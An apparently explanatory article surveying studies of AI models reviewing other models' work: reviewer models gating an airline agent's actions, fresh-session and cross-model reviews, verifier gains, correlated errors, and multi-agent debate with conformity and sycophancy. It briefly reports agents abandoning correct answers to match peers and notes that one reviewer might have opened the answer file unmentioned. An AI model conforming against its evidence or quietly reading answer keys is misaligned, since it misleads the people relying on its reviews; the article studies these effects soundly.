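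The main test had 50 simulated airline tasks. In 24, the agent should refuse the request, and in 26 it should act after following the right steps. The reviewer was always the same model as the agent. A task counted as passed only if the agent succeeded in all four trials. PolicyGuard raised the share of tasks passed from 46% to 58% with GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With PolicyGuard, all three agents passed all 24 refusal tasks.

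Kang, Yu and Hwang tested whether the conversation mattered by removing it from a simpler version without the checklist. On the tasks that required action, GPT 5.4 succeeded in 26.0% of its trials when the reviewer could see the conversation. When the conversation was removed, the reviewer blocked every action and the agent failed all 104 trials. The agent's score on the refusal tasks rose slightly, from 95.8% to 99.0%, because blocking every action works well when the right response is to refuse. The result follows partly from the policy, since a reviewer that cannot see the customer's agreement has no basis for confirming that the agent obtained it.

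Kang, Yu and Hwang also show mathematically that a better model cannot make up for this missing information. Let *A* be the action and *p* the probability that it complies with the policy, given both the action and the history. The reviewer states a probability, and its error is the squared difference between that probability and the truth (1 if the action complies, 0 if not). For a reviewer that sees only the action, the lowest possible average error is

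```
E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]
```

E stands for an average. The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history. The second is the extra error from hiding the history, and depends on how much *p* varies between histories that lead to the same action. Suppose the customer agreed in half of the cases that produce a certain booking command, and the booking complies only if the customer agreed. With the history, *p* is always 1 or 0 and the error can be zero. Without it, the reviewer's best answer is always 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25.

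GPT 5.4 succeeded on 50% of the tasks when the acting agent checked its own actions, and on 58% when a separate reviewer checked them with the same policy and checklist. Both could see the conversation, but the separate reviewer received it as a record inside its prompt, so the agent's statements did not appear as the reviewer's own turns. A user may therefore be able to give a reviewer the conversation without recreating a same-session review. This needs more testing, because the difference was only four tasks with one model. The gains were also much smaller in two further tests, on retail and telecom support, at about one task out of 114 in each.

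Long conversations are expensive to copy, and a user may prefer to give the reviewer a summary. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured what happens to correct judgements when part of the record disappears. They used about 2,200 items from four collections of agent tasks, seven models and four ways of conducting the review. The reviewer first saw the full record, then a version with some of the evidence hidden, and finally the record with that evidence restored. The researchers hid evidence in three ways:

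- They combined several steps into one higher-level action. Of the judgements that had been correct with the full record, 31.0% failed.
- They showed the result of work that the agent had delegated, but not the work itself. The failure rate was 30.9%.
- They replaced an earlier part of the history with a marker and kept the recent part. The failure rate was 20.3%.

The reviewer could fail by giving a wrong verdict or no verdict, and its instructions affected how often each happened. When it was asked only for a verdict on the combined steps, 15.8% of the previously correct judgements became wrong and 0.7% were replaced by no verdict. When it first had to assess whether the evidence was sufficient, 10.6% became wrong and 24.0% were replaced by no verdict. A user may well prefer a reviewer that gives no verdict when it cannot tell, even though its total failure rate is higher.

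Restoring the hidden evidence recovered 85.5% of the failed judgements and caused 5.2% of the surviving ones to fail. In a smaller test with two models, asking again with the same reduced record recovered 22.5% to 33.1% of the failures, so some evidently came from unstable answers rather than missing evidence. Restoring only the names of the missing steps recovered 34.0% to 53.9%, and restoring their full content recovered 73.6% to 82.5%.

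Sheshanarayana and Goli followed only judgements that started out correct, so their failure rates don't measure the loss in overall accuracy. Some wrong judgements may have become right. Their shortened histories also contained a marker where a careful person would have written a summary. But the difference between the results of restoring names and restoring content suggests that a reviewer needs the details, so a user who cannot include the whole conversation should copy the relevant sentences word for word.

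### A review request for the business-day function

The request below states the requirement and leaves out the author's defence of the code. It follows from the results above, although no experiment has tested this wording.

```text
Review the Python function below.

Requirements
- Count the days from Monday to Friday between two dates,
  including both dates.
- Public holidays on those days count as business days.
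- If end is earlier than start, return 0.
- start and end are date objects. The file already imports timedelta.

From the customer's message: "The courier doesn't deliver on
Saturdays or Sundays."

def business_days(start, end):
    """Count the business days from start to end, inclusive."""
    days = 0
    while start <= end:
        if start.weekday() < 6:
            days += 1
        start += timedelta(days=1)
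    return days

Look for inputs that make the function break a requirement. For each one, give the dates, the number the function returns, the number it should return and the line responsible.

Work through a full week from Monday to Sunday, and a single Saturday.
If you need information that is missing here, say what it is.
If the function meets the requirements, say so.
```

The request does not mention that the model told the user the function skips weekends, or that the user was happy with it. It also omits the delivery page, because the reviewer does not need to know where the number will appear. The request includes the customer's sentence because it explains why Saturdays should not count. The note about `timedelta` keeps the reviewer from wrongly reporting a missing import.

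Asking for inputs that break a requirement directs the reviewer towards violations, so it may raise more false alarms. The user can check each reported violation by running the function on the dates given. A correct reply would report the Saturday error with dates that show it, such as Monday 5 October to Sunday 11 October 2026. If the courier did deliver on Saturdays, the user would change the first requirement and the customer's sentence, and the reviewer should then find nothing wrong with that line.

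## Adding a second review: another round, another session or another model

A single review may miss the Saturday error even when the user has written a careful request. The user can ask for another round, start a second review in another new session, or give the function to a different model. All three usually turn up a few more errors, but they also produce more false alarms for the user to read.

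### A second round

In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song tested whether a follow-up improves a fresh-context review. The experiment reused the 30 artifacts and 150 planted errors from *Cross-Context Review*, and Claude Opus 4.6 again did all the reviewing. The fullest version had four steps:

1. A reviewer reads the artifact and lists its errors.
2. The model writes follow-up questions for the author.
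3. A new session answers them in the author's place. It sees the artifact and the questions, but not the production session.
4. A second reviewer, also in a new session, reads the artifact together with the questions and answers and looks for further errors.

In two simpler versions, the second reviewer saw either the artifact and the questions or just the artifact. Song ran the artifact-only version once on each artifact and every other condition three times. Each artifact contained five planted errors, and the table gives averages per artifact.

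| Review | Findings | Planted errors found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 9.3 | 2.64 | 5.23 | 29.7% | 52.9% | 37.6% |
| Plus a second, with questions | 15.4 | 2.96 | 9.17 | 19.7% | 59.1% | 29.3% |
| Plus a second, with questions and answers | 15.2 | 3.03 | 8.47 | 20.4% | 60.7% | 30.3% |
| Plus a second, artifact only | 18.4 | 3.10 | 9.70 | 16.8% | 62.0% | 26.3% |

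The findings missing from the middle columns are repeats, which describe a planted error that the list already contains.

With questions and answers, false alarms rose by 62%, from 5.23 to 8.47 per artifact, and the second round found a new planted error in only half of the artifacts. F1 was significantly lower than for a single review, and it fell furthest when the second reviewer started from the artifact alone. Song concludes that one round is best. Recall improved by about 8 points with questions and answers, although Song's later cross-model paper reports no improvement in recall from the same experiment.

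### Why the scores fell

Song attributes the drop to "false positive pressure", meaning that the first round finds the easy errors and a reviewer then asked for more makes some up. In one run on a code artifact, only one of the seven findings the second reviewer added matched a planted error. The others were speculative worries about performance, style points and hypothetical edge cases. Song's explanation is plausible in this case because the prompt had told the reviewer to focus on new errors.

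Pressure to find something new after the real errors run out does not explain the worst result well. The second reviewer that saw only the artifact was not told about the earlier review, so it was under no such pressure. It still added 4.47 false alarms, slightly fewer than the 5.23 in an ordinary first review. The reviewer with questions and answers added 3.24, a rise of 62%. A second review as noisy as the first would have doubled the false alarms, so that rise is smaller than a user should expect from repetition alone. There were also real errors left to find, because the first round had missed nearly half of them.

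The scoring explains more of the drop. Song combined the findings from both rounds into one list and compared it with the list from a single review. A repeated finding counted against precision, so a second reviewer that confirmed the Saturday error would have lowered the score. If each error counts only once, the averages in the table give an F1 gap of about 6 points between one review and two independent ones, down from about 10. The longer list is still less precise, but the experiment doesn't show that the model reviews worse the second time.

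Song got an F1 of 39.3% by keeping only the findings that at least two of three separate reviews reported, compared with 37.6% for a single review. Song did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

In a pilot of the question-and-answer exchange, the prompt asked the second reviewer to check the author's answers as well as the artifact. In one case, three of the reviewer's four new findings criticised the answers instead. Song rewrote the prompt to forbid this, but false alarms fell only from 11.4 to 10.5 per artifact. A third round lowered F1 further, from 27.0% to 21.6%, though the pilot covered only ten artifacts.

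### Whether the later audit changes these results

The run that Song later excluded from *Cross-Context Review* was a same-session review. *More Rounds, More Noise* contains no same-session reviews, and its single-review baseline came from new sessions, so the audit does not affect its comparison between one round and two. Its introduction, however, still repeats the superseded figures for same-session review.

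The new baseline is also puzzling because Claude Opus 4.6 scored an F1 of 37.6% here and 28.6% in the earlier experiment, on the same artifacts. Song attributes the increase to an improved matching program, which handles Korean word endings better. But a matching program cannot change how many findings a reviewer reports, and that number rose from 4.5 to 9.3 per artifact. Either the reviews were different, or the earlier records left out some findings. Either way, scores from the two experiments are not comparable.

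### A reviewer from another developer

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song had other models review the same artifacts. The study has ten conditions with 90 sessions each. Four are the same-model reviews from *Cross-Context Review*. The other six are the reviews described earlier by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the original request.

None of the outside reviewers had a significantly higher F1 than Claude Opus 4.6 in a new session. The best, GPT-5.4 given the request, scored 32.3% against Claude's 28.6% (p = 1.00 after correction for nine comparisons). The table compares the four models on the same prompt, which contained only the artifact.

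| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

The models differ more in recall than in F1. GPT-5.4 found about 40% of the planted errors in an average review and Claude Opus 4.6 found about 27%, a difference that matters to a user who can dismiss false alarms quickly. Song did not test recall separately, and there is some doubt about GPT-5.4's result because it ran as an agent that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the file with the answers, but the model could have opened it without mentioning it.

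Which outside model reviews the work seems to matter more than whether the reviewer is an outside model. With the request included, GPT-5.4 scored 8.3 points more than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The uncorrected p-value for that gap is 0.020, or 0.071 if failed calls count as reviews that found nothing. Flash also scored lower than Claude Opus 4.6 in a new session. However, the study tested only one model at each level of ability, so it can't separate ability from other differences between the models.

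### What two reviews find together

A second model could be worth using even if it is no better than the first, provided it finds different errors. Song checked this with the first run of each review:

```
found by Claude Opus 4.6        56
found by GPT-5.4                64
found by both                   35
found by at least one           56 + 64 − 35 = 85 of 150
```

Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, each in a new session, together found 64 errors, or 43% of those planted. A pair of reviews by two different models found 57%, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.006 after correction).

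But one review by GPT-5.4 found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together, so the mixed pair may have done better simply because GPT-5.4 is the stronger reviewer on these artifacts. Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews tests this. After Song dropped an artifact on which a call had failed, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The gain was 4.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so it could easily be chance.

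These totals also depend on the run. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better in its first run than in the other two. Across all combinations of runs, the mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and the Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to the first mixed pair raised the total from 85 errors found to 87.

Song also tried the comparison on existing data from ReaLMistake, a collection of model responses with known errors. Replacing one of two same-model checks with a check by Claude 3 Opus changed recall by 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. The models were from early 2024 and judged whole responses instead of listing errors, so this result neither confirms nor contradicts the main one.

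### Measuring how far the misses coincide

Any two imperfect reviewers will find more together than either does alone, unless one finds nothing that the other missed. The useful comparison is with two reviewers whose successes are independent, meaning that whether one finds an error has no bearing on whether the other does. For such reviewers,

```
share found by at least one = a + b − a × b
```

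where *a* and *b* are the shares that each finds. Here *a* is 56 / 150 = 0.373 and *b* is 64 / 150 = 0.427, so the formula gives 0.373 + 0.427 − 0.159 = 0.641. Independent reviewers would have found about 64% of the errors, or 96. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found 85. Both missed 65 errors, where independence predicts 54.

Their misses were therefore correlated. Some planted errors are probably harder for any reviewer to find, so similar training need not be the cause. Differences between artifacts can't explain all of the correlation, because the total also falls short when Song does the calculation separately within each artifact. The matching program might also contribute, if some of its descriptions of planted errors are hard to match however well a reviewer explains the problem.

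Jaccard similarity measures the same overlap by dividing the number of errors both reviewers found by the number at least one found. For this pair it is 35 out of 85, or 41%. Independent reviewers would have shared about 24 errors out of 96, or 25%. If Claude Opus 4.6 had found nothing that GPT-5.4 missed, the similarity would have been 56 out of 64, or 88%. Two artifact-only reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 had an average similarity of 52%, so changing the model reduced the overlap.

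Two reviewers can have low similarity simply because one found fewer errors. If one reviewer finds 60 errors and another finds only 15 of those 60, their similarity is 25%, even though the second found nothing new. When the outside reviewers saw the request and Claude Opus 4.6 saw only the artifact, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower average similarity to Claude than GPT-5.4 did (36.5% against 46.1%). This may be partly because Flash found fewer errors.

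### Code, documents and unfamiliar tools

The ranking of the reviewers changed with the type of artifact. On code, Claude Opus 4.6 in a new session had an F1 of 40.7%, higher than any outside reviewer. On technical tutorials, the six outside conditions scored 30.1% to 42.1%, and the four same-model conditions scored 17.4% to 24.5%. Song suggests, though the experiment doesn't test this, that the model that wrote the code understands its structure better, while a different model brings different expectations to a document.

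Song tentatively advises users to prefer the same model for code and an outside model for documents, but I would not choose a reviewer by file type on this evidence. The study used only ten artifacts of each type, and Song did not test these differences for significance. On code, GPT-5.4 with the request found slightly more of the planted errors than Claude Opus 4.6 (40.0% against 36.7%). It scored lower because its precision was 35.6% instead of 46.9%, and precision is the less reliable measure in Song's data.

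Outside reviewers also raised false alarms because of gaps in their knowledge. Song sorted 1,995 of their false alarms by keyword, without checking the sorting by hand, and attributed 187 to gaps or preferences in the reviewer's training. In 136 of these, the reviewer reported that a feature or tool did not exist. Several of the artifacts dealt with recent AI tools, which may not have been in every reviewer's training data. A user will meet the same problem when code calls a function that a library added last month. The reviewer may sound confident, but the user can quickly check the library's documentation.

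### Why different models make the same mistakes

Correlated misses also occur outside Song's artifacts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models on multiple-choice questions. One set of answers came from HELM, Stanford's public comparison of models, and covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with one right and three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

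Models from the same company had more errors in common. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, and on HELM accuracy had a larger effect than company. Two strong models from competing developers may therefore be less independent than they appear. The leaderboards cover models from 2025 and earlier, so the errors of current models could be more or less correlated.

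Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the answer key. A judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it rejected right answers to questions it got wrong. A reviewer can make both mistakes. If it also mistakenly treats Python's days as numbered from 1 to 7, it will accept `< 6` in the business-day function, even if a different company trained it and the session is new.

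Models that choose the same wrong option may not miss the same planted errors. A reviewer may notice a flaw in someone else's text even if it would have made the same mistake itself, especially when the flaw contradicts another part of the text.

### Checking its own, a relative's or a stranger's answers

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied the choice of reviewer by having models solve problems and then judge one another's answers as correct or incorrect. They tested 37 open models from seven families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen3, on nine sets of problems ranging from Sudoku to general knowledge. In their main analysis, 21 models judged their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models in other families.

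They scored each pairing by its *verifier gain*:

```
gain = share of accepted answers that are right
       − share of all answers that are right
```

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 60 are right. The judge accepts 54 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. Then 54 / 72 = 75% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 15 points over the original 60%. This is roughly the improvement a developer would get by having the first model try again until the judge accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues ran that procedure on 144 pairings, and the measured improvements followed the predicted ones more closely as they allowed more attempts.

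Gains were largest when the judge came from a different model family, smaller when it came from the same family, and smallest when a model judged its own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems did not gain more from judging their own answers, and they accepted a larger share of the wrong ones. Lu and colleagues also found that judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

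The judge received only the problem and the answer, not the conversation that produced the answer. Some of the disadvantage of self-review therefore remains even when the user opens a new session, as one would expect if the model lacks the knowledge to see its mistake or finds its own reasoning convincing.

The reasoning models in the study, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained very little from judging their own solutions. Lu and colleagues suspect these models had already checked their work while solving the problems. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

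The comparison between the settings is somewhat uneven because a strong model judging its own answers has few errors to filter out, while the average across other families includes small, inaccurate models whose answers leave far more room for improvement. All the models were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the problems had definite answers, unlike most documents.

Judges helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, where checking a solution can be much easier than finding it. They helped less with factual questions, where a judge needs much the same knowledge as the model that answered, so a source is a better check on a doubtful fact than a second model.

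### When the reviewer is weaker than the writer

When one model reviews another's work, it can matter a lot which one writes the draft and which one reviews it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 116 medium and hard programming problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run the code, and had to return a final program. Hidden tests then checked whether that program was correct.

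| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Wrong drafts repaired | Right drafts broken | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | | | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4% | | | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |

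Claude's reviews improved GPT-5.5's programs, but GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's programs worse. Both effects were statistically significant, though the second only just (p = 0.046 after correction). If a different point of view mattered most, both models' reviews should have helped.

The final score depended mostly on the reviewer. The models solved about 90% of the problems when Claude reviewed and about 84% when GPT-5.5 did, whichever model had written the draft. This may be because a reviewer that has to return a whole program can ignore the draft and solve the problem again. The result might be different if the reviewer only listed errors.

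GPT-5.5 also gained 12.9 points from reviewing its own drafts, compared with 18.1 from Claude's reviews. A second look by the same model can evidently help when its first attempts are often wrong. Still, Claude alone solved slightly more problems than the best pair, at about half the cost. A user with access to a stronger model should probably consider having it write the program instead of reviewing another model's draft.

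### What the extra findings cost

The findings from a second review take time to read. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, the round with questions and answers produced 5.9 more findings per artifact and caught 0.39 more planted errors, so a user would read about 15 more findings for each additional error caught. At two minutes per finding, that takes half an hour, which might be worthwhile for code that handles payments but not for the slides of an internal talk.

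The reviewers' own severity labels do not save much of this work. In Song's cross-model study, outside reviewers labelled 70.0% of their correct findings major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false alarms. If a user read only the findings with those labels, the share of correct ones would rise from about 28% to 33%, but the user would miss almost a third of the planted errors the reviewers had found.

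Another model can help sort valid review comments from false alarms. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) reports that using three reviewers instead of one found more of the key bugs but raised more false alarms, and that adding a step to check the comments markedly improved overall performance. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SWR-Bench*, tested a similar arrangement on 1,000 real code changes from GitHub. A model received several reviews of the same change and kept only the points it judged valid. This raised F1 by up to 43.67%, so repeated reviews can help if something filters them before they reach the user.

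Reviews cost money too, and comparisons that give each method the same number of calls can hide large differences in cost. Xiang and colleagues used two calls whether GPT-5.5 or Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's draft, but the two calls cost about 40% more when Claude was the reviewer. Song's comparison of review pairs also matches the number of calls but not the amount of computation. Song recorded token counts only for the Gemini models, so the study cannot show whether two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 cost more or less than a mixed pair, or how much either pair cost per error found.

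## Review by agents that discuss with each other

When reviewers work separately, every false alarm reaches the user, and nobody corrects a reviewer that missed an error. A discussion might solve both problems. A reviewer that found the Saturday error could explain it to the others, and they could talk it out of a wrong finding, but they could also talk it out of a correct one. Most experiments on such discussions use questions with a single right answer instead of reviews, so their results are only a rough guide to what reviewers would do.

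### How a debate works

Researchers call this arrangement *multi-agent debate*. It usually has five steps:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent receives the question again, together with the other agents' answers and reasoning and usually its own.
3. Each agent keeps or changes its answer.
4. The agents repeat the exchange for a fixed number of rounds.
5. A majority vote decides, or a judge reads the debate and picks an answer.

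The agents are often copies of one model, and their first answers differ only because the model picks its words partly at random.

A vote helps most when the voters make different mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each give the right verdict 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of the time. If they are always right or wrong together, the majority is right only 70% of the time, so the second and third reviewers add nothing. Copies of one model start somewhere in between, because they share many of their errors.

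### Where the agents lose their independence

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how much independence is left after a debate. They used three copies of a model at a time and repeated the experiment with three small open models. For comparison, the same agents revised their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's. From the correlation ρ between the agents' successes, they calculated how many independent voters the group was worth:

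```
effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)
```

Three agents count as three voters if their errors are unrelated, and as one if they always succeed or fail together. On questions where the first answers had differed, the debating agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds, while the agents that revised alone counted as 1.70 to 2.10.

Much of the influence takes effect as soon as an agent reads the others' messages. Batra and colleagues took the responses in which an agent changed its answer and made the agent answer again before it had written any reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, this immediate answer matched the one it gave after reasoning in 65.4% of cases, compared with 22.3% when the agent had changed its answer without seeing any other agent's. The other two models showed the same pattern. The reasoning that a user reads in the transcript may therefore be a justification for a decision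 the agent had already made. However, the other agents' reasoning, with the answers removed, moved Qwen's decision about twice as much as the answers alone did, so the agents were not just counting votes.

When a group split two to one and later became unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. The majority is often right. For two of the models, three rounds of debate were 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote on the first answers, while the third model's gain of 0.5 points could be chance. But three agents that debated were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more likely to all agree on the same wrong answer than three that revised alone. Unanimity after a discussion is therefore weaker evidence of a sound review than it seems.

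### Agreeable and contrary agents

A developer might try to prevent this by telling the agents to disagree more. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested how agreeable the agents should be. It defines sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. A sycophantic debater gives up a right answer to match another agent's wrong one, and a sycophantic judge repeats a polished or confident answer without checking it.

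Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B debated multiple-choice questions in groups of two or three for five rounds. A system prompt set each debater's character on a scale from 1, a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to 8, a "peacemaker" that agrees even if this makes the answer less accurate.

The worst-performing pairs usually consisted of two very agreeable debaters. The best tended to combine a troublemaker with a more agreeable partner, and Yao and colleagues recommend such mixtures. However, the gains were small. On one set of commonsense questions, two Qwen agents scored 83.62% without instructions about character and 83.87% with the best of the settings tested, while a single Qwen agent scored 85.50%. Trying dozens of settings and reporting the best one would produce a gain of that size by chance. A Qwen agent paired with a Llama agent did best on the same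 questions when both were troublemakers, which doesn't fit the recommendation.

Yao and colleagues also varied the judge's character along the same scale, but this hardly changed the results. Whether there was a judge made more difference. They looked at debates in which the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right. In pairs without a judge, 80% to 86% of these debates on the commonsense questions failed to end with both agents right. With a judge, the wrong answer won in 36% to 41%. The comparison favours the judge somewhat, because a pair that still disagreed at the end counted as a failure, whereas the judge had to choose.

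A developer should not tell reviewers to seek agreement, but there is little evidence that fine-tuning their characters is worth the effort.

### Discussing or revising alone

Letting agents read one another's work also takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues had already found that debate did worse than a majority vote with the same number of responses. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) asked in *The Cost of Consensus* whether discussion adds anything once the agents have had a chance to revise.

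Teams of ten copies of a small model answered over three rounds. In the debate condition, each agent saw its own previous answer and those of the nine others. In the self-correction condition, the agents received the same request to revise but saw only their own answer. In a third condition, the agents saw reasoning about entirely different problems, to check whether a longer prompt containing others' reasoning changes the result regardless of what that reasoning is about. In every condition, the team's most common answer counted as its final answer.

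One test, GSM-Hard, consists of grade-school word problems with unusually large numbers. The other, MMLU-Hard, covers subjects such as college physics, formal logic and accounting. The table shows accuracy after three rounds and the average number of tokens per problem.

| Test and model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction | Tokens, debate | Tokens, self-correction |
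|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
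| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate never beat self-correction, and it used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because each agent read nine other answers. The differences for Llama could be due to chance. On GSM-Hard, Qwen did better after reading solutions to unrelated problems than after reading its teammates' solutions. Bertalanič and Fortuna caution that the unrelated solutions may have shown Qwen some useful arithmetic.

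They describe three ways in which debate fails:

- Conformity: agents adopt the most common answer from the previous round. The rate reached 85.5% for Qwen on MMLU-Hard.
- Fragility: reading other solutions disrupts reasoning that was correct. Ministral abandoned 70.0% of its right answers on GSM-Hard.
- Consensus collapse: at least one agent has the right answer, but the vote picks a wrong one. This happened to Ministral on 32.3% of the GSM-Hard problems.

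Some of Ministral's apparent fragility on GSM-Hard may come from truncated answers. Agents could write at most 350 tokens per turn on that test. The same limit had cut off so many of Ministral's answers on MMLU-Hard that Bertalanič and Fortuna raised it to 1,024 there.

Consensus collapse also happens without debate. In the study's GSM-Hard results, the vote among Qwen agents lost a right answer on 5.7% of problems after debate and on 9.3% after self-correction, and Llama showed the same pattern. But debate more often left no agent with the right answer. At least one Qwen agent was right on 64.5% of problems after debate, compared with 70.3% after self-correction. This is more worrying for a review, because a user can still notice a finding that was outvoted, but not one that every reviewer has dropped.

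Self-correction succeeded here, but in the early experiments models made their answers worse by reviewing them. The prompts may explain some of the difference, because the first prompt limited the agents to four lines of reasoning and left more to improve. The teams also had ten votes, so the table does not show that one agent would gain as much from revising alone.

### Whether a dropped objection can be recovered

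An agent that changes its answer may have been persuaded, or it may just be repeating what the others wrote. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) looked for the difference in the models' internal activity. It used two-step questions, such as asking for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is. To answer "Madrid", a model has to work out that the country is Spain, but nobody in the conversation mentions Spain.

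The agent first answered alone. If it was right, three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", and the agent answered again. At that point, Ni and Zou read its internal state with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a state is likely to lead the model to produce. They measured how often the unspoken premise (Spain) was among the top 100 candidates and subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity.

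In a follow-up, the researchers replaced the agent's first answer in the transcript with "(answer submitted)". The table shows how often each model gave in. For the agents that gave in, it also shows how much more often the original premise was among the top candidates than the unrelated entity was.

| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Gave in, own answer hidden | Premise, own answer visible | Premise, own answer hidden |
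|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 85 points | 43 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 22 points | 29 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 24 points | 37 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 3 points | 25 points |

Agents that switched to the majority's answer often still represented the premise of their original answer. The number of agents that agree can therefore overstate how far the majority convinced those that switched.

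Agents that had never answered before also represented the premise while giving the majority's answer, so the model was probably working it out again from the question rather than secretly holding on to an earlier objection. Ni and Zou call it a represented premise, not a belief. A low reading is also hard to interpret. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a particular answer whatever they thought, the premise almost disappeared in three of the four models, although nobody had argued against it.

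Ni and Zou also tried to restore the original answers of agents that had given in, by strengthening the premise in the agents' internal state. For Qwen3.5-4B, the original answer then became the most likely one in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated entity. The effect was weaker in Qwen3.6-27B and absent in the other two models. In free debates among three copies of a model, they compared a vote on the stated answers with a vote on the answers that ranked highest internally. After the first exchange, the vote on the stated answers was at least as accurate for every model.

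Reading internal states is therefore not yet a practical way to recover lost objections, and users of commercial models usually can't access them. A developer can get most of the benefit by saving each reviewer's first report before the discussion. If a finding disappears during the discussion, the user can still look it up or give it to a reviewer in a new session.

The experiment also suggests that a reviewer should be able to see its own first report during the discussion. When the first answer was hidden, three of the four models gave in more often, and Qwen3.5-4B's rate rose from 8% of the questions to 89%. Kumaran and colleagues found the same attachment to a visible answer, which can preserve a mistaken objection as well as a correct one.

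### Removing the names

Another way to reduce the pressure is to hide which agent wrote which answer. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied cases in which an agent and a peer had given different answers in the previous round. *Conformity* is the share of these cases in which the agent then adopts the peer's answer, and *obstinacy* is the share in which it repeats its own. The gap is conformity minus obstinacy, so it is positive when the agent adopts its peer's answer more often than it repeats its own.

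Some of that may be reasonable, because the peer may have the better answer. Choi and colleagues therefore split the gap into two parts:

```
gap = [(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer)
       + (weight of peer's name − weight of own name)] / total
```

The total of the agent's beliefs and the weights converts the result into a difference between probabilities. If all the agents are copies of one model, their answers are equally good on average, so the first part should average to zero, and any remaining gap comes from the labels.

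In the main experiment, each of five agents saw one peer's answer. On the medical questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-32B had a conformity of 0.800 and an obstinacy of 0.192, a gap of 0.608. When Choi and colleagues removed the labels showing the agent which answer was its own, conformity fell to 0.512 and obstinacy rose to 0.488, narrowing the gap to 0.024. Agents gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, but corrected a wrong answer only 14.9% less often.

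Removing the labels did not always work this well. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions, the gap went from 0.151 to −0.157, which means the agent went from following its peer slightly too often to keeping its own answer slightly too often. But across five models and four tests, the labels made agents favour their peers in 18 of 20 combinations.

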